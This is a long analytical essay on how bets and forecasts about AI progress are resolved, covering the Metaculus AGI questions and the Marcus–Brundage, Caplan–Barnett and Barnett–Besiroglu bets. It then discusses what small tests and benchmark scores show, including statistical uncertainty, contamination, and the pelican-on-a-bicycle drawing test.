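The two sides of a bet need to agree on what counts as success, because a bet has to end with one answer. METR, by contrast, could publish three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and leave readers to choose among them.

### From a vague question to a narrow task

"Will AI understand scenes by 2028?" is a bad question to bet on because both sides could look at the same pictures and believe they had won. Forecasters therefore replace it with a narrow task and write resolution criteria, the conditions that decide the outcome. The blogger Freddie deBoer preferred economic figures for a similar reason when he offered Scott Alexander a bet that the economy would stay roughly normal through February 2029. DeBoer complained in the offer, quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, that terms like AGI (artificial general intelligence) let people change the criteria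 later.

Even a forecast about an economic figure needs careful wording. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a wager in which five people staked a total of $300,000 on whether US GDP per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a quick recovery from a deep recession wouldn't count.

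A prompt test needs more decisions. Suppose the question is whether an image model will draw a blue cup on a red book by the end of 2028. The criteria have to cover six points:

1. System: whether a model counts if only its developer can use it.
2. Date: whether the model must merely exist by the deadline or must also have produced the picture.
3. Attempts: how many pictures the tester may generate, and whether the tester may reword the prompt.
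4. Pass standard: which conditions the picture must meet, and whether turquoise is blue.
5. Resolver: which person, panel or platform applies the criteria.
6. Appeal: who can challenge the verdict, and who has the last word.

Alexander's five-prompt bet ran into trouble over several of these points in 2022 and ended only in 2025, when its judge, the writer Gwern, agreed that Alexander had won, according to *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

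### Four tests for a single system

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction. One of its best-known questions is when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general AI" system. The system must pass four tests and be unified, meaning a developer can't bundle together a separate program for each test. The table shows how two resolvers could read each clause.

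| Clause | A lenient resolver might accept | A strict resolver might require |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | ordinary people mistaking it for a person in short chats | repeated success against judges skilled at exposing machines |
| Scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | a published score on any similar set | a score on sentences the model can't have seen |
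| Scores at the 75th percentile or better in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | a good score on a new exam | evidence of what the training data contained |
| Learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explores all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play | a model that has read about the game | learning from the screen and the standard controls alone |
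| Is one unified system | one product that combines several models | one model that can explain its answers and describe its progress in the game |

The question stays open until a single system meets every clause, so the date depends on whichever clause takes longest. The Winograd clause is unlikely to be the last one met, since models had already passed its required score on the original schemas by 2019. The SAT clause is probably no obstacle either. It requires a 75th-percentile score, which the question's author gave as 600 for 2016. The author described all the tests as easy for a typical college-educated person, though by definition only about a quarter of students reach the 75th percentile.

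The limit on SAT exams in the training data is much harder to satisfy. Developers train language models on a large share of the public web, where SAT papers from 2015 to 2020 are easy to find, and they rarely publish a full list of what they used, so a strict resolver may never be able to confirm that a leading model was trained on fewer than ten exams. The limit has probably become harder to meet over time, because developers have tended to train newer models on more text.

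A lenient resolver would consider the purpose of the limit, presumably to stop a model from passing by remembering the answers. A good score on an exam written after the model's training would serve that purpose well. But the clause also calls for an exam from around 2015 to 2020, so this substitute, though the best one, would also depart from the wording on the exam's date.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who notices a weakness can keep asking about it, whereas the questions on an SAT paper are fixed. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest that ended in 2019 without anyone winning its silver medal, so a resolver has to decide whether some other Turing test is similar enough. Leading chatbots also normally say that they are AI, so a developer would have to make one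 pretend to be human.

Traders have worried about other clauses. In Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet no because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. Montezuma's Revenge is a real obstacle, if only because companies have little commercial reason to test new models on an old Atari game.

The unity clause may be easier to meet than it sounds. A developer could further train one language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the game. The same network could then do all of these tasks and talk about what it was doing. It would arguably satisfy the clause as worded, although hardly anyone would consider it more general than before.

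When the Manifold market opened, Metaculus's community prediction was 18 October 2025. In late July 2026, the prediction on Metaculus's own list of AGI questions was 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The predicted date became nearly three years later during a period of rapid progress. It seems more likely that forecasters had underestimated how awkward some of the clauses are than that they had simply been too optimistic at first.

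Metaculus also has a question about the first "general AI" system, with harder tests and a community date of October 2032 on the same list. Its resolution rule, which Manifold reproduces, gives three ways to settle it, and the first to happen counts:

- someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria
- the developers make a confident and credible statement that their system could meet them
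- a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote

The first way requires strict evidence. The second could let an interested party settle the question without running the tests, if the resolver found the statement credible.

### Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the 2022 test of DALL-E 2, made a broader bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI systems can perform at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will donate $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

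The tasks run below roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Task | What someone can check | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify | whether the converted proof is valid | whether it proves the original theorem |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | the length and the results of tests | whether the tests cover enough |
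| Learn almost any new video game within hours | progress in the game | which games to use, what counts as the basics |
| Write legal briefs without invented cases | whether each case exists | whether the brief is cogent and persuasive |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | whether reliable sources support each fact | whether the writing is engaging |
| Answer questions about a new novel | plot and characters | motives, meaning beyond the text |
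| Follow a new film | plot and characters | knowing when to laugh |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery | whether the result holds up | whether it is important enough |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | how much people helped | quality |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | how much people helped | quality |

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. Even if AI does the first seven perfectly, it must also produce a Nobel-calibre discovery, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or Pulitzer-calibre books for him to win. The outcome may therefore depend on one of the tasks that give the judges the most discretion, even if the panel checks the others carefully.

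Both sides have to agree on the panel's members, who may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They may also pass a task that no system has yet attempted, if they think it would have been feasible by the deadline at a modest cost. The terms suggest about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. Allowing untried tasks to pass avoids the Atari problem, where a test goes unmet because nobody bothers to run it, but the panel may then have to grade a model's likely performance without seeing any output.

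The terms don't limit the number of attempts. A million dollars could pay for a great many screenplays, and one might be excellent. But someone would have to find it, and reading thousands of scripts to choose the best is arguably more than "little or no human involvement". The tasks about code and novels include the word "reliably", so a single success wouldn't be enough.

Two tasks have changed since the original proposals. The biographies and obituaries now have to match those in the New York Times in length and quality. The proof task originally covered arbitrary proofs from the literature, and the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. After he discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had framed it, Marcus and Brundage restricted it to papers that build on mathematics already in a formal library, or nearly so. The AI passes if it converts all 20 proofs in a sample of 20 papers.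 Under this every-time rule, a system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time. The judges have the final say here too.

At odds of ten to one, Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning to break even. Even if he were certain that AI would manage eight tasks under lenient grading but fewer under strict grading, he would need to be 91% sure that the panel would be lenient. However, the stakes are weaker evidence of his beliefs than they look, because both men have promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result only changes which charities get the money.

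In early 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. Forecasters on related questions gave AI a 99% chance of reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030 and a 90% chance of converting arbitrary proofs. The later deadline explains some of the difference between these figures and Brundage's 17%, and the three hardest tasks probably explain much of the rest. Models have improved a great deal since those forecasts, so the chances may be quite different now.

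### An economics exam graded by the sceptic

In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that AI wouldn't be able to get A's on his exams six years later. He made the bet with Matthew Barnett, who worked at the research organisation Epoch AI.

The terms Caplan sets out in *AI Bet!* cover all six points on the earlier list. Barnett chooses the AI. By 30 January 2029, Caplan gives it his six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each, and grades the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five. Each man staked $500, and Barnett paid his share in advance.

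Caplan grades the exams that decide his own bet, so Barnett's right to appeal matters. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or graded unfairly, he can take it to the economist Alex Tabarrok. Tabarrok can't raise the grade, but he can throw out the exam and replace it with an earlier one. If he throws out more than four, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back. Caplan has no similar right to appeal, which is reasonable because he does the grading.

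Three months later, a reader gave GPT-4 the exam that ChatGPT had got a D on. Caplan graded its answers 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* includes every answer with its grade, so readers can see how strict he was.

The exam allows partial credit and has a generous scale, with an A starting at 60. In the true-or-false section, GPT-4 chose the wrong option for two of the six questions but still got 7 of the 20 points on those two. A question about the minimum wage required a clearly labelled diagram, which GPT-4 couldn't draw, so it described one in words, and Caplan gave the answer 17 out of 20. He nearly took off two more points because it left out the effects on employers and investors, then realised that the question didn't require them. Only two of the eight answers got full marks. Without partial credit,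 GPT-4 would have scored 20 and got an F.

Barnett graded GPT-4 on this exam himself and also gave it an A. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he writes that he tried to copy Caplan's nitpicky style but may have made mistakes because he isn't an economics professor. He and Caplan had bet against each other, so their agreement on the grade is fairly reassuring, though Barnett knew how Caplan had graded ChatGPT.

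A bigger concern was that GPT-4 might have seen the answers, which Caplan had published on his blog. Friends told him that its training data was too old to include them. A new exam was a better check, and in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90.

The economist Steven Landsburg got a very different result in April 2023. According to *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on exam questions from his second-year course at the University of Rochester. A commenter on his earlier post, *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023), suggested as an explanation that Caplan's new exam mainly tested whether the model could repeat Caplan's political positions, which were all over the internet.

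Caplan's first exam gives this objection some support. GPT-4's two perfect answers were about what the economists Paul Krugman and Landsburg had written. It did worst on a question where it had to work out how licensing car mechanics would affect wages. This doesn't affect who wins the bet, which is about Caplan's exams, but it matters to anyone treating the result as evidence that AI understands economics.

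Caplan admitted that GPT-4 had proved him wrong about the pace of progress, but he didn't concede the bet. He gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That fits an AI with a 90% chance of an A on each exam, which would get fewer than five A's on six exams about 11% of the time. The terms allow the exams to be held as late as January 2029. Traders on Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance, according to a copy of the site from February 2025.

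### Seven benchmark thresholds

Barnett had been on the sceptical side himself in April 2022. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, were responding to a post that gave a better than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They listed seven events and bet that no more than one would happen:

1. A model scores above 80% on every one of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test.
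2. A company trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ calculations or with $1 billion worth of computing.
3. A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
4. A model solves more than 80% of the hardest programming problems in a set called APPS, with one attempt at each and every test passed.
5. An AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
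6. A robot loads and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed without breaking anything.
7. Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for a deadline of January 2026 and three to one in their favour for January 2030. One person accepted each version. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

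Most of the criteria rely on published scores, so a judge has less to do than in the other bets. Barnett also chose benchmarks because people with different theories of how AI will develop could all accept them. The robot criterion needed more detailed rules. Any video had to show at least ten dishes and allow viewers to calculate the speed, and the error rate had to be below 1%. If the two sides disagreed, they would email the robot study's first author to ask whether the system qualified, so the developer would settle the dispute.

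The bet ended early. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. Barnett didn't think he had lost yet, but he thought he almost certainly would, and that any win would probably be on a technicality. One of the winners accepted the money but wanted to be able to return it if things turned out differently.

If they had continued, they would have had plenty to argue about. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, and one commenter thought it had probably met the first condition. Barnett replied that this average doesn't guarantee at least 80% in all 57 subjects. They also disagreed about the second condition, because a company that owns a $2 billion supercomputer may use it to train ten models.

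Another clause excluded any model whose training data contained some of the test questions. On a strict reading, this creates the same problem as the SAT clause on Metaculus. Barnett and Besiroglu could therefore have challenged nearly every benchmark result, but they conceded without doing so.

Barnett criticized the criteria more harshly than his opponents did. When he finally downloaded the MATH problems, he found that many were routine, and he later estimated that these made up about 80% of the set. The tests in APPS sometimes passed incorrect programs. Someone who guesses on MMLU gets 25%, so a score of 80% was less impressive than it sounded. He still thought the dishwasher condition was good.

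Some readers objected that the bet didn't test the claim it was responding to. Someone could believe in a 30% chance of dangerous AI and reasonably turn down an even bet on the seven events. An AI might also become dangerous without being able to handle dishes. Barnett thought that AI could do well on all the benchmarks long before it transformed the economy. He still thought so after conceding, but he expected the transformation sooner than before.

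### The price of an uncertain grader

A forecaster who doesn't know how strictly the resolver will grade has to include that uncertainty in the forecast. Suppose the question is whether an image model will pass a certain prompt test by the end of next year, and the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the model will meet the strict standard and a 40% chance that it will meet only the lenient one.

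| Best standard the model meets | Probability | Strict resolver | Lenient resolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | yes | yes |
| Lenient only | 40% | no | yes |
| Neither | 30% | no | no |

With a strict resolver, the chance of a "yes" is 30%. With a lenient one, it is 30% + 40%, or 70%. If either kind of resolver is equally likely, the forecast should be:

0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50

If s is the chance that the model meets the strict standard, m the chance that it meets only the lenient one, and q the chance that the resolver grades leniently, the forecast probability of a yes is s + qm. This assumes that the resolver's strictness doesn't depend on how good the model turns out to be.

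A reader who sees only the 50% can't tell which probabilities produced it. A forecaster would also say 50% if the two standards were identical and the model had an even chance of meeting them, or if the model had a 10% chance of meeting the strict standard and an 80% chance of meeting only the lenient one. In the last case, the 50% mostly reflects uncertainty about which standard the resolver will apply.

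The price can also change without any news about AI. If the site announces a strict resolver, the fair price falls from 50% to 30%. A trader who learned this early could profit without knowing anything about image models.

If the deadline passes and the best picture meets only the lenient standard, the fair price is still 50%, even though everyone has seen the picture. More research into image models wouldn't help at that point. A forecaster could therefore publish the 30% and the 70% along with the 50%, and say which resolver each figure is based on.

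### Letter and spirit

A resolver can apply the exact wording or try to answer the question people meant. Literal resolution is easier to predict, which is valuable to anyone with money at stake, but it can give an answer that nearly everyone knows is wrong.

*Mantic Monday*, a column on Alexander's blog, describes several such cases from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events. One market was on how many people had watched the Oscars, and under its rules the first figure from a major news source would decide the outcome. The New York Times published a preliminary figure within minutes and a higher one the next day. Kalshi, the company running the market, used the first. Another market was on whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian town, and its rules relied on a research institute's map. Shortly before the deadline, the map falsely showed the town as captured, and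 the market resolved "yes". The institute later said the change was unapproved.

A test that relies on one leaderboard or one company's announcement could fail in the same way. So naming a source reduces arguments about judgment but makes the result depend on that source being correct on a particular day.

Judging by intent would avoid both of those results, but people often disagree about the intent too. Caplan once bet the writer Mark Steyn that no major country would officially withdraw from the EU before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but didn't officially withdraw until 31 January 2020, so Caplan won by a month. *Steyn on Our EU Bet* quotes Steyn accepting the loss gracefully. Caplan's win looks like a technicality if the bet was meant to test whether a country like Britain would leave, but if it was meant to test whether the EU would fall apart, a win for Steyn would have been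 the technicality.

Intent is also hard to predict. On Polymarket, another prediction market, owners of a cryptocurrency vote on disputed outcomes, and those who vote with the minority lose some of their money to the majority, so they have a reason to guess what others will decide. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, and voters changed sides several times before settling on "no". Despite the large stakes, the meaning of "suit" was unclear, as the meaning of "farmer" was in Alexander's bet.

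Such cases are rare. Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi about five thousand, and the column counts only one of its examples as a real process breakdown. Questions about AI may do worse, because terms like "general" and "understand" are vaguer than most of what people bet on. A tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the general AI question would resolve because of a system the market's creator wouldn't call AGI.

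Some bettors accept the uncertainty and choose a person they trust to judge. In a bet with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about whether AGI will exist by 2030, an arbiter will decide whether there is convincing evidence of it, with some guidelines about what to look for. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan again judges his own bet. He loses if he finds it plausible that, in any year up to 2044, the world economy has reached four times its 2024 size or shrunk to half. He must consider the economy's real size and not just official figures. He has a reason to be strict, but this is partly offset because the outcome only has to be plausible for him to lose.

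For a small prompt test, it is probably best to apply the wording wherever it is clear and let a neutral judge use the stated purpose to decide the rest. The bettors can also practise beforehand, which people betting on wars or elections can't do. They can generate a few dozen pictures with an existing model, grade them separately, and compare the results. If they disagree about whether a turquoise cup passes, they can add a rule about turquoise before the bet starts.

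## What a pass shows about a model's ability

A resolver's verdict ends a bet, but people usually want to draw some conclusion about the model as well. A pass can support three claims, each broader than the last:

1. The model can do these prompts.
2. It can do other prompts like them.
3. It has the general ability that the author wanted the prompts to stand for, such as combining familiar things into a scene nobody has drawn before.

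### What each claim needs

To support a claim about the prompts themselves, a test needs correct grading and enough attempts at each prompt. In Surge's test, DALL-E 3 drew the cat in a top hat correctly nine times out of ten, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. Another hundred pictures from the same prompt would narrow that range, but finding out whether the model can draw a goose in a bonnet would require a different prompt.

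NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the institute's work on the statistics of AI tests, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider margins of error because they account for chance in which questions ended up in the test. NIST found pairs of text models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model can therefore beat another on a set of prompts while giving a tester little reason to expect the same result on the next set.

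The choice of questions matters more for some tasks than for others. NIST compares two sets of puzzles on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, but their performance varied more from question to question. On puzzles about whether an argument is logically valid, they were less consistent on any one question, and their performance varied less from question to question. Writing more questions would therefore help more with the table problems, and repeating each question would help more with the logic puzzles.

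A claim about a model's general ability needs evidence from tasks that look different from the prompts. METR (2026) looked for such evidence on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems that OpenAI audited. Four maintainers of software projects in the set reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected many that passed the automatic tests. Maintainers may reject working code because it is hard to read, for example, so passing the tests doesn't show that a change is good enough to accept.

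### How little five prompts pin down

Suppose a model passes three prompts out of five. Its observed pass rate is 60%, but its underlying rate, meaning the share of all similar prompts that it would pass, could be very different. An exact 95% interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. At the lower end, a model would have only a 2.5% chance of passing three or more prompts. At the upper end, it would have only a 2.5% chance of passing three or fewer. If p is the underlying rate:

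- lower end: 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.147
- upper end: 1 − 5p⁴(1 − p) − p⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.947

The interval for the model's true pass rate runs from about 15% to 95%. It rules out a model that almost never passes such prompts and one that almost always does, but not much else. The same observed pass rate in a larger test would give a much narrower interval.

| Result | Exact 95% interval |
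|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 57% to 63% |

Comparing two models is harder still. If one passes all five prompts and another passes three, they may still be equally good. When two equally good models pass eight of their ten attempts between them, one model will pass all five and the other three 44% of the time.

Even these intervals are too narrow for most small tests, because the calculation assumes that the prompts were drawn at random from all prompts of that kind. Alexander wrote five image prompts that he expected to be hard, and nobody has a list of all such prompts to draw from. The interval accounts for chance in a random draw, but not for how people select prompts. A critic who collects prompts that models have failed will get a pass rate that is too low, and a company choosing examples for an advertisement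 will get one that is too high.

Prompts by one author also tend to resemble each other. Four of Alexander's five put something odd on or in an animal, such as the bell on the llama's tail. A model that couldn't do this would fail all four for the same reason, so they provide less information than four unrelated prompts.

People who write prompts often misjudge how hard they are. NIST used the results of 22 text models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions. The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

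### Has anyone trained on the pelican?

A model may also pass a famous prompt because its company trained it on that prompt. Willison chose the pelican partly because he thought no such drawings were available for training, but his test was not yet well known. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) argued that a company that trained on the prompt would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican, he would ask it to draw other animals on other vehicles, and notably worse results would make the training obvious. He also quoted an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, who had denied that the company tries to improve its models' SVG art.

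In April 2026, the small Qwen model beat Claude Opus 4.7 at drawing a pelican riding a bicycle, as Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*. He was slightly suspicious, so he tried one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo riding a unicycle. Qwen won again with a flamingo in sunglasses and a bow tie, but the two prompts are quite similar. Topfi, a commenter on the discussion site Hacker News, asked the same Qwen model for a sloth riding a skateboard and got something barely recognisable. Neither result is strong evidence, since each rests on one or two drawings and Topfi was looking for a bad one.

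Castillo ran a much larger test in July 2026. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts with nearly the same wording as Willison's. Seven models from different companies drew each prompt three times, producing 1,008 drawings. Whenever a model didn't return a valid drawing, he retried until it did, but he needed only 11 retries. GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge model, rated the animal, the vehicle and the action from 1 to 5, and each drawing's score was the average of the three ratings.

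Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. These low ranks don't look like the result of special training, but they don't rule it out, because some things are harder to draw than others. The judge found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycles. A model trained on pelicans and bicycles could still draw a cat on a skateboard better than a pelican on a bicycle.

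Castillo therefore used a regression, a statistical method that here splits each score into several parts:

score = the company's general level + the difficulty of the combination + the company's boost on pelicans + its boost on bicycles + its further boost on pelicans riding bicycles + chance

Suppose drawings of pelicans on bicycles average 3.0 points across all the companies, and one company's drawings usually score 0.4 points above average. Its pelicans on bicycles should then score about 3.4. If they score 3.9, and its other pelicans and other bicycles score no better than expected, its boost on the famous combination is 0.5 points.

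No company had a statistically significant boost on the combination of pelicans and bicycles. The largest was 0.35 points for GLM-5.2, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The boosts on pelicans in general were all between −0.11 and +0.14. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a boost of 0.27 points on bicycles that would be significant on its own (p = 0.022). But Castillo ran 21 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about one of them would look significant by chance.

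### What Castillo's test could have missed

The estimates have an average margin of error of about ±0.6 points, on a scale where the worst and best scores are only four points apart. If a company's true boost were 0.6 points, the result would be significant only about half the time. The boost would have to be nearly 0.9 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Castillo had a budget of about $80 and only three drawings per company of the combination that matters most.

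Every score also comes from a single judge model, and he didn't check how consistent it was. The judge is related to one of the models in the test, GPT-5.6 Terra. This probably matters less than it seems, because a bias toward a company's style should raise that company's scores on all 48 combinations, and the regression measures differences between combinations. A judge that can't tell a good pelican from a mediocre one would be a bigger problem, since it could hide a real boost.

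The regression also can't detect a gain shared equally by all seven companies, because it compares each company with the average. Castillo doesn't list this limitation. If all seven had trained on the pelican prompt and gained equally, the combination would appear easier to draw. Its 42nd place makes a large shared gain unlikely, but it might have come last without such training.

Some people have looked for signs of memorisation in the scene that models draw. OtherShrezzing, another Hacker News commenter, pointed out that models draw pelicans in much the same style even though the prompt doesn't specify one. Willison agreed that there was a bias toward a red bicycle going from left to right. In Castillo's test, all 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination had every drawing facing the same way. But 81% of all the bicycle drawings faced right, as did 20 of the 21 antelopes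 on scooters. Photographers also tend to show a bicycle's right side, where the chain is, so models have probably seen far more bicycles facing right.

### Training on drawings in general

If a company trained its model on all sorts of SVG drawings, the model's results would improve across the whole grid, and Castillo's method couldn't distinguish that from a model that is better in general. He thinks such training is the more plausible explanation, and notes that Google openly works on SVG drawing. OtherShrezzing suspected that a data company sells a private collection of well-drawn animals on vehicles. Willison replied that someone would probably have told him by now if one did.

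One could reply that training for the test is fine, because a model that can draw any animal on any vehicle has learned to draw, which is useful. That seems right if a pass is meant to show how the model would do on similar prompts. A good pelican would be poor evidence that a model can draw flamingos if it had trained on the exact pelican prompt, but not if it had trained on drawings in general.

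But training models to draw in general is a more serious worry for anyone who treats the pelican as a sign of general ability. The pelican was informative only as long as better models drew better ones without special training. If companies now train for drawing directly, better pelicans may reflect only that training. In that case, we would expect results like the small Qwen model's win over Opus 4.7.

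How widely this worry applies depends on whether models still improve at things nobody trains them for. OtherShrezzing thinks they have improved meaningfully only where companies focused their training. Someone else in the discussion disagreed, having found each recent generation seriously better at researching subjects such as the history of contra dance. Companies probably don't train for that subject specifically, though better training in research generally would also help with it.

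### What happens when familiar prompts change

Tests with more exact answers provide better evidence about familiarity. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn existing maths problems into templates. Each template has a question with blanks, a program that fills them with suitable values, and a program that computes the answer. The answer program had to reproduce the known answer to the original problem before the researchers used it on new problems.

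One study compared 16 models on the old and new versions of four sets of problems, including AIME, GSM8K and Beyond-AIME. AIME is an American competition for strong school students, and its problems are hard and widely available online. GSM8K is just as widely available, but its school-level problems are easy for these models. Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as AIME but much less well known.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a similar comparison for coding, repeating an earlier study by Lo and Lo. The comparison uses 89 familiar tasks with small changes to the requirements or the starting code.

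| Problems | Models | Original | Changed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | average of 16 | 84% | 70% | −14 |
| AIME 2025 | average of 16 | 79% | 72% | −7 |
| GSM8K | average of 16 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Beyond-AIME | average of 16 | 58% | 57% | −1 |
| Coding tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 84% | 68% | −16 |
| Coding tasks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76% | 63% | −13 |

A drop alone could mean that the new versions are harder. The maths results are more convincing than the coding ones because scores on Beyond-AIME hardly changed after the same process. The drop was twice as large for the 2024 competition as for the 2025 one, which had been online for less time. This remained true when other language models wrote the templates. The original numbers in AIME problems could still be unusually convenient, but that wouldn't easily explain the difference between the two years.

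The size of the effect varied between models. MiniMax M2 lost 29 points on AIME 2024, and GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth. The average model still solved 70% of the new problems, so most of its original score reflected an ability to solve similar problems, and the rest came from familiarity with the original ones.

A model can pass a test because it has memorised the problems and their solutions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model, on HumanEval, whose problems were written by hand to prevent this. After solving one problem, the model reproduced the next ones word for word, along with their official solutions, including a typing error. It reproduced 96% of the problems in this way. Its score was 100%, or under 4% if every reproduced problem counts as a failure. Its real ability is presumably somewhere between the two, since it might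 have been able to solve some of the problems it had memorised.

Image models show a similar weakness with unusual scenes. For *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), Lei, Pu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write scenarios in three versions, then reviewed 3,000 scenarios and kept 1,092. The first version follows the ordinary laws of nature or society, the second changes a law and describes what the picture should show, and the third changes the law but leaves the model to work out the result. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 0.93, 0.76 and 0.67 out of 1 on the three versions, and Qwen-Image scored 0.80, 0.38 and 0.23.

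These drops exaggerate the effect somewhat, because if a model scored below 0.5 on the ordinary version of a scenario, Lei and colleagues set its scores on the other two to zero, whatever the pictures looked like. They also ran a simpler test that replaced common pairs of objects with rare ones without changing the laws. Ten models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones. So an odd combination makes a prompt harder, but these models could still draw most of the rare pairs.

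Familiarity may also help models in ways other than remembering answers. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs questions about factual documents with questions about invented ones that have the same structure. Accuracy fell by up to 15.7% on the invented versions, but models seldom gave the answer from the real document by mistake. They seem to reason better about familiar material.

### Keeping a test fresh, and what it costs

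Keeping the prompts secret is the simplest protection. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outside researchers can contribute their own data and receive a comparison of leading models in return. But secrecy removes the main advantage of a small test, which is that readers can look at the prompts and disagree with the grades. Prompts are also hard to keep secret. Willison could no longer use the flamingo as a secret prompt once he had published it, and anyone who tests a model through a company's website sends the company the prompt.

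Fresh variants let the tester publish old questions and keep generating new ones. Cheng and colleagues paid about $100 to turn all 1,319 GSM8K problems into templates and about $11 for each AIME problem, and each further variant costs almost nothing. This works only where a program can compute the answer. A template can produce new image prompts just as cheaply, but someone still has to grade the pictures.

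Variants can also be easier or harder than the original. When Cheng and colleagues tried to make harder versions of some very difficult olympiad problems, average accuracy rose from 32% to 45%. They suggest that this was partly because the original problems had been chosen because they were hard for strong models. Similarly, a replacement for a famous prompt that models kept failing may be easier only because nobody chose it for its failures.

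Swapping objects, as Castillo did, shows whether a model's success depends on one combination. He needed 48 prompts to examine one combination, and a regression because the combinations weren't equally hard. Swapping the roles and keeping the objects takes less work. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* changes "a tiger chasing a rabbit" to "a rabbit chasing a tiger", so that a model can't succeed just by drawing the usual scene.

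A tester can write new prompts after a model's release, when it is too late for the model to have trained on them, but scores from different years then no longer measure the same thing. Running the older models on the new prompts fixes this, as long as developers still offer those models. The protection lasts only until the next models train on the published prompts, and a model that can search the web may find them sooner. Cheng and colleagues suggest using both old and new problems to test their explanation that scores drop when the numbers are changed because models are familiar with the original problems. If they are right, changing the numbers should lower scores on the old problems but not on problems that appeared after all the models finished training.

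### Why a failure may not show inability

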